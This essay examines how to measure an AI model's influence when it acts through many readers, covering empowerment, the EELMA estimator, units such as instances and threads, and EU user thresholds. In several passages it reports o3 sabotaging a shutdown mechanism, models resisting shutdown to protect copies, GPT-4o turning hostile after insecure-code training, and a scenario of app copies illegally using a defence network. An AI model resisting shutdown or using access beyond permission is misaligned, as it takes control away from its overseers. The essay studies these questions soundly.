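# How to count an AI model's influence when it acts through many readers and users

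## Measures of reach and the case of a widely read model

A reach measure assigns a number to how far an agent's influence extends, whether in bits, people or amount of change. The best-known one dates from 2005 and suits machines that act directly on their surroundings. Interest in measuring the influence of AI systems has since grown. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, argue that recognising an AI that is amassing power requires some way to measure power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), about people losing control of their economies and cultures in small steps, calls for monitoring how deployed AI systems influence their users.

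A language model changes the world mostly through people who read its answers and then act, and one model may have millions of readers. It is unclear what a reach measure should count for such a model. It helps to start with the robot, because the counting works in that case.

### A robot in a room

Suppose a robot stands in a square room. Its sensor reports which of the four corners it is in, and each of its four commands always drives it to a different corner. How much influence does it have over what it will sense next?

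The number of commands available to a robot does not reliably measure its influence, because two commands may have the same result and one command may have different results on different days. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv raised this difficulty in *Empowerment* (2005) and turned to information theory, the mathematics Claude Shannon developed for communication lines. They treat the robot's action as the message sent and its later sensor reading as the message received.

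The first quantity needed is entropy, H(S), which is the uncertainty about the reading S before anyone looks. A fair coin toss has one bit of it, and four equally likely corners have two bits. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once somebody knows the action A. Mutual information is the difference between them, that is, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

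If the robot uses its four commands equally often, H(S) is 2 bits and H(S | A) is zero, so the mutual information is 2 bits. A second robot with the same motors could do everything the first one does, but it drives to one corner 97% of the time and to each of the other three 1% of the time. Its mutual information is only about 0.24 bits, because an observer could nearly always guess the reading without knowing the command.

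Channel capacity removes the dependence on habit. It is the largest mutual information between input and output that any way of choosing the inputs can achieve. Klyubin and his co-authors define empowerment as the channel capacity from an agent's next n actions to its sensor reading once it has carried them out:

Empowerment = max I(A; S), where the maximum runs over all probability distributions p(a) of the action sequences

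Both robots have an empowerment of 2 bits. *Empowerment — An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that in a world without chance, the formula simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach and tell apart. Four states give 2 bits, eight give 3, and a robot whose commands do nothing can reach only one state and has zero bits.

Empowerment depends as much on an agent's situation as on the agent itself. In one of the 2005 experiments, a simulated agent lived on a grid with a signal source at the centre. Its sensor gave one of 16 readings for the rough direction of the source, so its empowerment could be at most 4 bits. An evolutionary algorithm picked the agent's moves, each at most four squares in any direction, and the experimenters measured empowerment over four steps. Agents that started close to the source reached 4 bits, while those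 that started twenty squares away reached 2.807 bits, the base-2 logarithm of seven, because they could not travel far enough in four steps to see the source from the other side.

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. It also measures causal effect, not just correlation. Salge and colleagues stress that the experimenter has to set the actions from outside, since merely watching would let a common cause pass for influence. A robot that drives to the east corner every evening has no power over the sunset, though its movements predict it well. The same mistake is possible with a model's readers, because someone who already favours one side of a question may word it so that the answer favours that side too.

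### What the definition takes as given

The formula contains an A and an S, and somebody has to decide what they stand for.

A belongs to the agent, so anyone using the formula must already know who the agent is. Klyubin and colleagues allow A to cover all of an agent's actuators together, so a robot with two arms is still one agent. They also imagine that the agent has "free will" and can perform any sequence of actions, which is a harmless assumption when one controller moves both arms.

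A third variable, the rest of the system, covers everything between the action and the sensor reading, including the floor, the walls and any other creatures in the room. A robot's casing can serve as the border between the robot and its surroundings. Salge and his co-authors note that an AI without a body needs some other clear interface between agent and world before anyone can compute its empowerment.

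Measuring empowerment also requires choosing which later states count. Turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right have the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the feeling in the hand counts too. The 2005 paper counts only what the agent itself perceives. A neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive any consequence, that control isn't part of your empowerment. The paper explicitly sets aside how much influence an agent appears to have from a "god's eye view".

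Later work treats this as the analyst's choice. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" that selects which components of the future state count. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), the value depends on a time horizon and a convention about resolution. In the square room, replacing the corner sensor with one that reports only the left or right half lowers empowerment from 2 bits to 1, although the robot moves exactly as before.

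### Who acts when a model answers

A model is one set of trained weights that can run as any number of copies. An instance is one running copy handling one conversation or task. The provider is the company that trains the model or runs it for others, and it can change the weights or the standing instructions. People ordinarily use the same product name for all three, but their reach can differ greatly.

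Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask which of the entities around a language model, if any, might be a mind. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) approaches this question with a classification by the philosopher David Chalmers. It separates the model from the physical instance (a piece of hardware running the model for a while), the virtual instance (the model as it takes part in a single conversation) and the thread (a series of virtual instances that carry on one conversation, for example when a provider switches models halfway). Hardware is a poor unit for counting because successive turns of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip serves several conversations at once. "Instance" here therefore means the virtual instance. Beckmann and Butlin also mention a proposal by Jones and colleagues that one may count language models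 at different levels in different contexts. The proposal was about identity, but it seems at least as reasonable for influence.

If the agent is a single instance, A is the text it writes in one conversation, and the formula applies much as it does to the robot. If the agent is all the instances together, the formula assumes a single chooser that can select any combination of a million answers. Such a chooser need not exist, because an instance answering one reader ordinarily has no information about what the others are writing.

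A choice made once, in the weights or the standing instructions, reaches every conversation, and the provider makes many of these choices. Anthropic asks its Claude models to think in similar terms in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how they should behave. Because many people with different purposes send Claude the same message, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". On this view, an instance deciding how to answer is in effect deciding for everyone who might have sent that message. According to the document, Anthropic can also see patterns across many interactions, which no instance can do and which single conversations may not reveal.

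### Influence through a reader

A model can affect the world directly, as when an instance with access to a computer deletes a file or places an order. Mediated influence is an effect that occurs only because a person or another system acts on the model's output. If a model recommends a pension fund and a reader moves her savings there, the transfer is a mediated effect. The reader is a direct user, meaning someone who interacts with the model. Her brother, who hears about the fund from her, is not a direct user, but the model's answer may also affect his savings.

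The mathematics allows us to treat the reader as part of the environment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate the empowerment of a human who shares an environment with a robot, and they average the robot's behaviour into that environment, where it helps determine the outcomes of the human's actions. If we calculated the AI model's empowerment instead and averaged in the reader's behaviour, her readiness to take advice would enter the calculation in the same way as a slippery floor does for a robot. Many people will find that an odd way to describe someone making up her mind, and whether to count effects that occur after the reader decides is one of the main disagreements about reach.

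The later states are also a problem, because most of what an instance senses is text from the other side of the conversation. The pension transfer happens elsewhere, usually after the conversation is over, and the instance never learns of it. Under the 2005 definition, taken strictly, the instance has no empowerment over the transfer, just as you have none over the neuron. Finding out what a model does to the world requires the outside view that the definition excludes, and a decision about which outside states matter and how long to wait for them.

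A larger number of bits doesn't necessarily mean a more important effect, either. The biologist Michael Levin's "cognitive light cone" measures the scale, in space and time, of the goals an agent can pursue. It doesn't measure the extent of the agent's influence, since an agent can affect far more or fewer people than the scale of its goals would suggest.

Empowerment doesn't take a person's goals into account. Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors prove that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can choose an interface that gives her broad control over things irrelevant to any goal she might hold, instead of one that would let her attain every such goal.

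### What researchers have measured so far

There appears to be no published measure, in bits, of a model's influence over its whole user base. The closest work covers only a single task or conversation.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) applies empowerment to language models that act through text. Its measure differs from the 2005 definition in two ways. It averages over what the agent actually does instead of taking the maximum over what it could do, and it targets the true state of the environment rather than the agent's view of it. In one test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in to the administration panel of a mock online shop. It succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True empowerment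 cannot fall below zero, so the negative figure comes from the estimation method. The measure can therefore flag a moment when an agent gains control, without anyone listing such moments beforehand.

Empowerment can also mislead. In a simulated retail help desk where all the models did badly, the smaller ones scored higher because they invented invalid commands that produced a wide variety of error messages. Song and colleagues also list as a limitation that empowerment leaves out "indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions, and actions", which is most of the influence of a model that acts mainly through readers.

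Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, come closer to measuring influence on readers. They compare how well a language model predicts a speaker's next words with and without access to what the other speaker said earlier, and give the difference in bits per token, a token being a word or part of one. In 300 conversations where one person tried to persuade another to give to charity, access to the persuader's earlier words improved prediction of the listener's words by an average of 1.70 bits per token, against 0.05 in the other direction. This measures prediction within a conversation, and no experimenter controlled what the persuader said. It also tracks what the listener says next, which may differ from what she later does. Turns in which the persuader told a personal story scored lower than others, but Goodall and colleagues warn against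 concluding that stories persuade less.

Population-scale work exists, but it measures influence in units other than bits. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) tracks words that ChatGPT favours as they enter spontaneous human speech. It shows that a model can affect word use across a population, but does not estimate how many bits any choice by the model or its provider carried. Research on AI systems that try to empower people has a similar gap. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) observes that the empowerment literature does not account for "aggregation across several humans". This refers to aggregation over the people whom an AI helps, which is a different problem from adding up an AI's own reach, but in both cases the theory for one agent gives no rule for many people.

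### One million readers and a referendum

To compare the possible rules, suppose a country holds a referendum between options A and B, and one million voters ask the same model about it beforehand. Each gets an answer that leans slightly toward A or B. A voter then chooses A with a probability of 51% if the answer leans toward A, and 49% if it leans toward B. All of them vote, and each decides without consulting the others.

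The figures are hypothetical, and the gap is deliberately small, so a reader's vote stays close to a coin toss whichever answer she gets. The example does not specify whether a shared choice tilts all one million answers the same way or each instance leans independently. It also does not specify whether an observer should look at one ballot, all the ballots or the result. How far does the model's influence extend?

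Few authors have argued about this question directly. Four rules for counting appear in definitions, laws and experiments, mostly in works with some other purpose, and using a rule there does not commit an author to a position on the wider question.

1. Count each conversation on its own, so that reach is what one instance can do to one reader.
2. Add up the effects on everyone whom the model reaches.
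3. Make one change to the model, and count how much the whole population changes as a result.
4. Stop the count where a reader makes her own decision, and attribute whatever follows to her.

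## Measuring each conversation on its own

The simplest rule treats every instance as a separate agent and measures what it can do in its own conversation. In the referendum example, an instance can move one voter's probability of choosing A by two percentage points. It can't observe or steer the other 999,999 conversations, and the voter chose the topic. If influence means the difference an agent's own choices make, as in the definition of empowerment, the instance influences only that one vote.

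The influence is tiny when measured in bits. An observer who knows nothing about the answer has one bit of uncertainty about the vote. Learning which way the answer leaned turns a 50–50 guess into a 51–49 guess, which still leaves 0.9997 bits of uncertainty. The channel capacity from answer to vote is therefore about 0.0003 bits.

Deployment breadth means how many people and software systems use a model, and in how many settings. On this view, it is a fact about how the model is distributed. Suppose a provider licenses the same weights to a law firm with ten employees and to a phone maker with ten million customers. An instance on a phone has no abilities that an instance at the firm lacks, so a measure of what the agent can do should give the same number for both. Someone who tests a model before release also doesn't know how many people will use it, and will want a result that stays the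 same when the provider gains customers.

### EELMA, a measure for a single run

The most developed version of this rule is Song and colleagues' measure, "effective empowerment", which they use to evaluate agents. They estimate it with a method called EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents). They take no position on how to count a model with many readers.

The definition starts from a state s of the environment, in which the agent takes an action a. It then looks at a later state s\*, a random number of steps ahead. The chance of a wait of k steps is (1 − γ)γ^k, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so the near future counts for more than the distant future. With γ at 0.9, for example, the average wait is nine steps. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the action and the later state, averaged over the states the agent visits:

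Effective empowerment = average of I(a; s\* | s) = average of log₂ [ P(s\* | s, a) / P(s\* | s) ]

The fraction is the probability of the later state given the action, divided by its probability for someone who didn't know the action. If the action doubled the probability of what happened next, that moment contributes one bit, and if the action made no difference, the moment contributes zero.

These probabilities are hard to estimate from text. The older method counts how often each action leads to each state, and it fails when "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" count as two different states. Song and colleagues first use a language model to convert each text into a short list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then train a network using a contrastive method. The network is given a moment from one run and has to pick the later state that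 followed it from a set that also includes later states from other runs. It does this once with the action hidden and once with the action visible. The improvement from seeing the action is the estimate of how much information the action carried.

The experimenters first tested the method on two problems for which they could also compute the true values. One was a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves from square to square and pushes boxes. The other was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with 81 possible arrangements of four disks on three rods. The rank correlation between estimated and true values, which is 1 when two lists are in exactly the same order, ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. As expected, an agent shut in between two squares scored very low, and one that could push its way out scored higher. When the experimenters removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment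 fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

It is less clear how well EELMA works when wording varies. After a language model paraphrased the gridworld descriptions, EELMA's typical error was 0.048 bits, compared with 0.302 for the counting method. For the Tower of Hanoi, EELMA's error was 0.127 bits in the main comparison, but in results given in an appendix, paraphrasing cut its average estimate from 0.223 bits to 0.025, when the true value was 0.295. Conversations with readers vary in wording far more than descriptions of a disk puzzle, so this weakness matters for applying EELMA to them.

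The next tests used WebArena, a benchmark made of imitation websites, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. On three of the four WebArena sites, agents with higher effective empowerment also did better at the tasks, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth, an online shop, showed no relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, although simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, never exceeded 0.16. Qwen2.5-32B left the imitation Reddit in 43 of 106 runs, mostly for the real one, and the variety of irrelevant pages it found there raised its score. In τ-bench's airline tasks, three sizes of Qwen model scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, in the same order as their success. The retail tasks are the help-desk case in which the order reversed.

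Song and colleagues want the number to indicate general ability. They adapt a proof by Myers and colleagues that, over long horizons, the square root of effective empowerment cannot exceed a constant times the agent's average reward across possible goals. The proof assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all states, that the agent can reach every state, and that it tends to choose actions in proportion to the reward they bring. These are strong assumptions, and an agent that helps people with ordinary requests probably violates the first. A single run is still a natural unit for measuring general ability, because starting a second copy of an agent doesn't make it more skilled.

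EELMA's use of data also shows how the counting rule works. One gridworld experiment averaged the results of 1,600 runs instead of adding them up, and the estimates stabilized with roughly half of the data. More runs make the figure more accurate without making it larger, so if each run had been a conversation with a different reader, 1,600 readers would have counted for as much as one.

The later state is always a state of the task environment, such as the position of the disks or the page open in the browser, so EELMA never measures what a reader does afterwards. An experimenter could in principle include the reader's later actions in the state, but she would have to observe them, which she couldn't do in a referendum with a secret ballot.

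### What people talk to when they use a chatbot

The case for measuring each conversation separately also depends on whether it makes sense to treat a conversation as a single agent. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people who use chatbots are talking to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He identifies these quasi-agents with "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads", not with the model or the hardware.

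Beckmann and Butlin set out the requirements behind his answer. Whatever we are talking to should really process what we type and produce the replies, last through the conversation, form a single system, and have reasonably coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it appears to have. The model meets these requirements poorly. It is an abstract function that stays the same while a conversation develops, and it behaves so differently across conversations that no one set of beliefs fits them all. For example, if a voter mentions that she is retired, only the answers in her conversation will reflect it.

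Chalmers's focus on the mechanics of LLMs suits a measure of influence, because the mechanics determine what an agent can affect. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, criticizes this focus because it avoids the question of experience, which Congdon finds more interesting.

Beckmann and Butlin propose a slightly smaller unit than the thread, based on how models process text. A model stores a record of its processing at each token and uses these records to produce later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, predicting the next token after 100 earlier ones draws on 64,000 links to these records. Some of the records resemble intentions. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before it began the new line. If the provider switches to another model halfway through a conversation,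 the new model can read the transcript but can't use the old model's records, and it may well settle on a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession, whereas Chalmers counts one thread.

Their disagreement affects a measure of reach only when the model changes during a conversation. Neither proposal connects one voter's conversation with another's, so both fit with counting conversations separately. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whom Beckmann and Butlin criticise, goes further and denies that anything psychologically connected lasts through even one conversation. One of his candidates for a conscious subject is a single pass of computation, which produces one token. Measuring influence per pass would be of little use, because one token rarely persuades anyone.

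The unit could also be much larger. On what Beckmann and Butlin call the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce its behaviour whenever it takes on a particular character, such as the helpful assistant. The same mind is then present in every conversation where that character appears. They point to experiments in which training on a narrow task changed a model's character well beyond that task. After researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave hostile, violent or deceptive answers to half of a set of test questions. This suggests that the character belongs to the model at least as much as to any conversation.

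They illustrate this with an engineer in the television series *Pantheon* whose captors run several uploaded copies of him at once and wipe their memories every day. No copy is aware of the others, yet it is natural to say that they are all him. If the same is true of a chatbot, measuring its influence one conversation at a time is like measuring a columnist's influence one subscriber at a time.

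Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between these views. Instances share no memory or train of thought, which they consider a significant disadvantage of the model-persona view. Two instances of the same character may even believe contradictory things because their users told them different stories. They add that if training ever removed every character but one, the view would imply exactly one mind per model.

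Even if the model-persona view is correct, it doesn't refute the rule of counting conversations separately. A single mind whose parts can't learn what the others are doing still can't choose freely among all the combinations of a million answers.

### Memory and messages between instances

The rule is most convincing when nothing passes between conversations, but many chatbots save notes about a user and add them to the prompt the next time she writes. In EELMA, memory counts as part of the prompt, and more memory raises the score. Giving an agent its three previous responses instead of none increased effective empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. In the login test, GPT-4o failed all 20 attempts without memory but succeeded in most runs when it remembered a single step. If Monday's conversation leaves notes for Thursday's, measuring Thursday's alone attributes to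 one instance abilities that came partly from another.

Readers also remember earlier conversations. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), an essay about how people recognise an AI's character, observes that an average user may feel able to recognise Claude from its behaviour without having any view on whether she is talking to a model, an instance or a thread. If the model gave her good advice about her pension last month, she may be more willing to accept what it tells her about the referendum, even though last month's instance no longer exists. Measuring only the new conversation would treat her trust as part of the environment, when earlier conversations with the same model created it.

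The rule can handle both cases if its unit is everything that passes between the model and one reader, rather than a single conversation. This extends Chalmers's idea of a memory thread across several conversations. The measure still excludes deployment breadth, because each of a million readers has a separate thread.

Measuring each conversation on its own is harder when instances exchange messages. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030 about a person who lets an app speed up his home internet. The app launches seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies, and the household ends up illegally using a defence contractor's network. It is hard to say how many agents did this. The scenario is plausible, since the developer of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, already advertised swarms of up to 100 sub-agents.

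Arbel and his co-authors, who are lawyers and a philosopher, ask whom the law should punish. They argue that the boundaries between agents should follow their goals, and illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both are content as long as either one gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one, or they will arrange for whichever twin suits them to take the punishment. On this approach, seventeen copies of a model working toward one goal could be a single agent, and so could a group of models from different companies that share a goal.

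The mathematics of empowerment also gives a reason to treat cooperating instances as one agent. Suppose a door opens only if two instances send the same digit, 0 or 1. If the second instance picks its digit at random, the first has no influence over the door, because it opens half the time whatever the first one sends. Likewise, the second has no influence if the first picks at random. Measured separately, each has zero bits of empowerment. If they can agree on their digits beforehand, they control the door completely and have one bit together. Measuring instances one at a time can therefore miss all of a coordinated group's influence.

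Instances might cooperate without exchanging messages if each one cares what happens to the others. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy, which suggests that some of them treat a copy's survival as partly their own. A model's view of its own boundaries may also depend on what people tell it. Douglas and colleagues found that describing a model's identity to it in different ways can change how it behaves, according to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026).

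None of this applies to the example of the million voters as described, because the instances answering them do not share memory or send each other messages. The conversation remains a defensible unit for ordinary question-and-answer use, but it is a poor one for teams of agents.

### A million small pushes

A more serious objection is that measuring each conversation separately can hide a large total effect, even when the instances are completely isolated. If all one million answers lean toward A instead of B, A can expect 20,000 more votes. An inspector examining the conversations one by one would find about 0.0003 bits in each and might reasonably conclude that the model has almost no influence on the referendum.

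The problem is worse with effective empowerment, which depends on what the agent actually does. If a model's answers always lean toward A, an observer learns nothing new from seeing which way a particular answer leaned, so the logarithm in the formula is zero. The more uniformly a model pushes its readers, the less of that push the measure records. Channel capacity avoids this problem because it covers what an instance could do, but it still yields only the 0.0003 bits.

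Defenders of the rule can reply that the 20,000 votes are real but measure the influence of whoever trained or deployed the model. That party made the choice that shaped all million answers, and can undo it. No instance decided that the answers should lean the same way. An instance may expect its copies to answer as it does, but on this view that doesn't mean it causes their answers. Performative power, the largest average change in a population that a firm can cause by changing its algorithm, also assigns the effect to the firm.

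Legal work on AI partly supports the reply. Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for tying each action by an AI to the human or company behind it, much as banks must identify their customers. They consider this essential for holding people to account. If all million answers trace back to the same provider, the provider is the obvious place to add them up.

They also argue that thin identity isn't enough. AI agents make many decisions that no human conceives of or reviews, and their goals come from a training process that nobody fully controls. A lean toward A could arise in the same way, without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it. The provider could still remove the lean, so it seems right to count the effect as part of the provider's reach, whether or not the provider also deserves the blame.

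Even if we assign the model's total influence to the deployer, someone still has to measure it. Scores for single conversations aren't enough, because they would be the same if the model had only ten readers. They also don't show whether the answers all lean one way or cancel out.

The reply works least well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If 5,000 companies each serve 200 of the voters, each company would account for about four of the 20,000 votes on average. The developer that trained the lean into the weights is in one sense responsible for all 20,000 votes, but it can no longer remove the lean from the copies other companies run.

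## Adding up the effects on everyone reached

Adding up the effects on everyone reached measures a model's influence without settling who is responsible for it. If 5,000 companies run copies of one model, people may disagree about which company influenced the referendum but still agree that the model's uniform lean toward A instead of B is worth 20,000 votes. The total is the same whether one company serves all the voters or 5,000 companies serve 200 each.

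*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this approach. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published it as one of six studies by outside experts on the EU's AI Act. It gives its authors' views, not the Commission's. It had the fairly narrow purpose of helping regulators decide which models need closer supervision.

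According to the study, chat assistants affect what information people see and how it is framed, which can gradually change what each user believes. One conversation with a biased model may matter very little, but when millions of people use the model, "these individual effects add up to a potential effect on society". The study's examples include a model that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it, one that reinforces gender stereotypes in creative writing, and one that misinforms people about climate change.

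A model can have this kind of effect without being especially capable or being misused, so tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, would miss the problem. Röttger and colleagues think that reach alone probably can't cause a catastrophe, but that its risks are "almost certainly materialising right now". They infer this from how widely people already use the models, and don't measure any change in beliefs. *Gradual Disempowerment* is more pessimistic about where slow changes can lead, although it is about AI in general, not the reach of one model.

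### Four factors in the total

The study doesn't write the sum out as a formula. One way to do so is:

Total effect = people reached × share exposed to the relevant content × average effect × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a model has 100 million users, and 10% of them ask it about a referendum. Its answers raise their probability of voting for A by two percentage points on average, and half of that increase remains on polling day. The total is 100,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 100,000 votes. These numbers are invented, and it is easy to think of reasons why any one of them might be ten times too high:

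| Factor | First guess | Lower guess | Why the lower guess might be right | Votes if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 100 million | 10 million | Most users live in other countries | 10,000 |
| Share exposed | 10% | 1% | Most users want help with homework or emails | 10,000 |
| Average effect | 2 points | 0.2 points | Most of those who ask have already decided | 10,000 |
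| Share that lasts | 50% | 5% | Most conversations took place months earlier | 10,000 |

If all four lower guesses are right, the model shifts ten votes instead of 100,000.

Smaller errors also multiply. Suppose the total is the product of four estimates, each of which could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, they will partly offset each other, and the total will typically be off by a factor of about nine. If they all point the same way, it will be off by a factor of 81. Anyone who publishes such a total should probably give a range rather than a single number.

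The formula is exact only if each average covers the right people. The average effect has to be taken over the users who ask about the referendum, and they may differ from the people in an experiment. Suppose nine in ten of those who ask have already decided and don't move, while the undecided tenth moves by two points. The correct average is 0.2 points. An experiment in which half the participants were undecided would find an average of one point, and multiplying that by the number of users would make the total five times too large.

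The unit also has to be a person, not a conversation. Experiments can estimate how far one conversation moves people, but someone who discusses the referendum with a chatbot ten times probably won't move ten times as far. She has only one vote, and by the tenth conversation she may have heard all the arguments.

### Counting direct users

Röttger and colleagues define reach as "the number of people who directly interact with a given GPAI model", where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. This includes people who type into a chatbot and developers whose programs send requests to the model. It excludes people who read an article without knowing that a model wrote it and people whose email passes through an AI spam filter. It also excludes a man whose sister tells him about a pension fund she heard about from the model, even if he moves his savings and she doesn't.

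The study leaves out people who are exposed only indirectly because counting them would put every internet user within reach of the major models, and the number would no longer help a regulator tell models apart. Leaving them out doesn't mean the effects on them are small. The study also excludes people who run a model privately for their own use, the general risks of AI (such as lost jobs), and the use of a model in critical places such as hospitals or power grids. A model that advises a few hundred grid operators would therefore have almost no reach under this definition.

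The proposed method of counting depends on how people get access to the model:

- For an app with accounts, the provider counts registered users who send more than N requests to the model in a given period, such as a month.
- For an app without accounts, it counts internet addresses that send more than N requests. This is less accurate because one person may use several addresses.
- For an API, a connection through which other software sends requests to the model, it counts the accounts that make more than N requests.

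The study recommends setting N above 1, to exclude one-off use, but low enough to include casual users. This seems sensible for measuring ordinary use, but it would exclude a voter who uses a chatbot once, to ask about the referendum, and votes based on the answer.

Counting API accounts can miss most of a model's users, since one account may belong to a company whose own app has a million customers. To reduce the problem, Röttger and colleagues would require the company that runs the app to report its users too. Some people would then be counted twice, such as those who use the model through two apps. The researchers expect the overall effect of this double counting to be negligible but give no figures.

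Each provider would report its counts every month, and a regulator would add them up for each model. Providers would have to report only if their number of users passed a first threshold, probably in the thousands, which the study expects would cover hundreds of providers. A model's reach would become a relevant factor in assessing its risk once its combined count passed a second threshold, probably in the millions. Very little public data exists for choosing the exact numbers, so the study suggests that reporting could begin several months before regulators set the thresholds.

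With a reporting threshold in the thousands, none of the 5,000 companies would have to report, because none has more than 200 users. The official count for a model with a million readers would then be zero. If a few large providers serve most users, as the study predicts, leaving out the small ones would make little difference. The missing share could be much larger for an open-weight model that many small companies run.

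The count would also apply to one specific version of a model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The study rejects surveys partly because users often don't know which version they are talking to. It also rejects public indicators such as downloads and news coverage, which show how popular a model is but not how many people use it. Counting by version has a drawback. If a provider moved half its users to a new version with the same bias, each version's count would be half the original, but the effect on society would stay the same.

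The larger limitation is that the study's definition covers only the first of the four factors. Röttger and colleagues assume that nobody can know what the conversations contain, so their count doesn't measure who was exposed to what. Two models with 50 million users each have equal reach, even if one is balanced and the other pushes everyone toward the same side. This is a serious defect in a measure of influence, but less serious in a test for deciding which providers should examine their models more closely, because that examination can include checks for bias.

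### User thresholds in European law

EU law already uses counts of this kind. The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and its Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider when deciding whether a model poses one. Most of the criteria concern the model itself, such as its size, training computation and benchmark results, but two concern its users. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. It must also consider the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

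Ten thousand business users is a low threshold for a leading model. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its models reached more than two million businesses, according to CTV News. A model available to all of them would pass if one in 200 were a registered business user established in the EU. The count is also a poor measure of how many people the model affects, because a bakery with three employees and a bank with 20 million customers each count as one business user. Passing the threshold doesn't settle the model's classification, because it is relevant to only one of the criteria.

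The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, relies more on user numbers. Search engines must publish their average monthly "active recipients" in the EU at least every six months, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Those with 45 million or more, about a tenth of the EU's population, can be designated "very large" search engines. They must then assess and reduce certain risks, including risks to elections.

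The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The Commission based its decision on OpenAI's own figure of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* that the Commission was still assessing the service when OpenAI published the figure in April, so passing the threshold was not enough by itself.

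In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) describe the 159.1 million as "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU. ChatGPT can answer a question by searching the web or by using what the model learned in training. The published figure covers only the search function, because that is the part of ChatGPT that fits the law's definition of a search engine. The figure therefore includes someone who looks up a restaurant through ChatGPT search but leaves out someone who asks how to vote and gets an answer without a search, even though the answer about voting is the one that could influence the referendum.

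The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and it is unclear whether the chat function will ever be designated separately. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest it may not need to be. The law requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they think there is a case for treating the chat function as one. Whether the rules apply would then depend on the number of search users, but the risk assessment would cover a much larger group.

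OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT Search in the EU for the six months to 30 September 2026. The number for the six months to March 2025 was 41.3 million, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. This rise doesn't show that ChatGPT's influence in Europe more than quadrupled. OpenAI has built search more deeply into the product, so part of the growth may come from existing users whose questions now lead to a web search. OpenAI also warns against using its figure for any purpose other than complying with the law.

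Adding such figures across services also counts some people more than once. PPC Land (2026) put the combined reach of ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day, at 262.9 million monthly users in the EU. Someone who uses all three is in that total three times.

### Why user numbers disagree

Worldwide figures are much larger but no easier to interpret. OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users. The two figures are not directly comparable because a weekly count is stricter than a monthly one.

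If 100 million people use a service every week and another 100 million use it on one random day each month, it has 200 million monthly users but only about 123 million in a typical week, because fewer than a quarter of the occasional users appear that week. For a referendum, the relevant number is how many people consulted the model at any time during the campaign. Neither figure exactly measures this.

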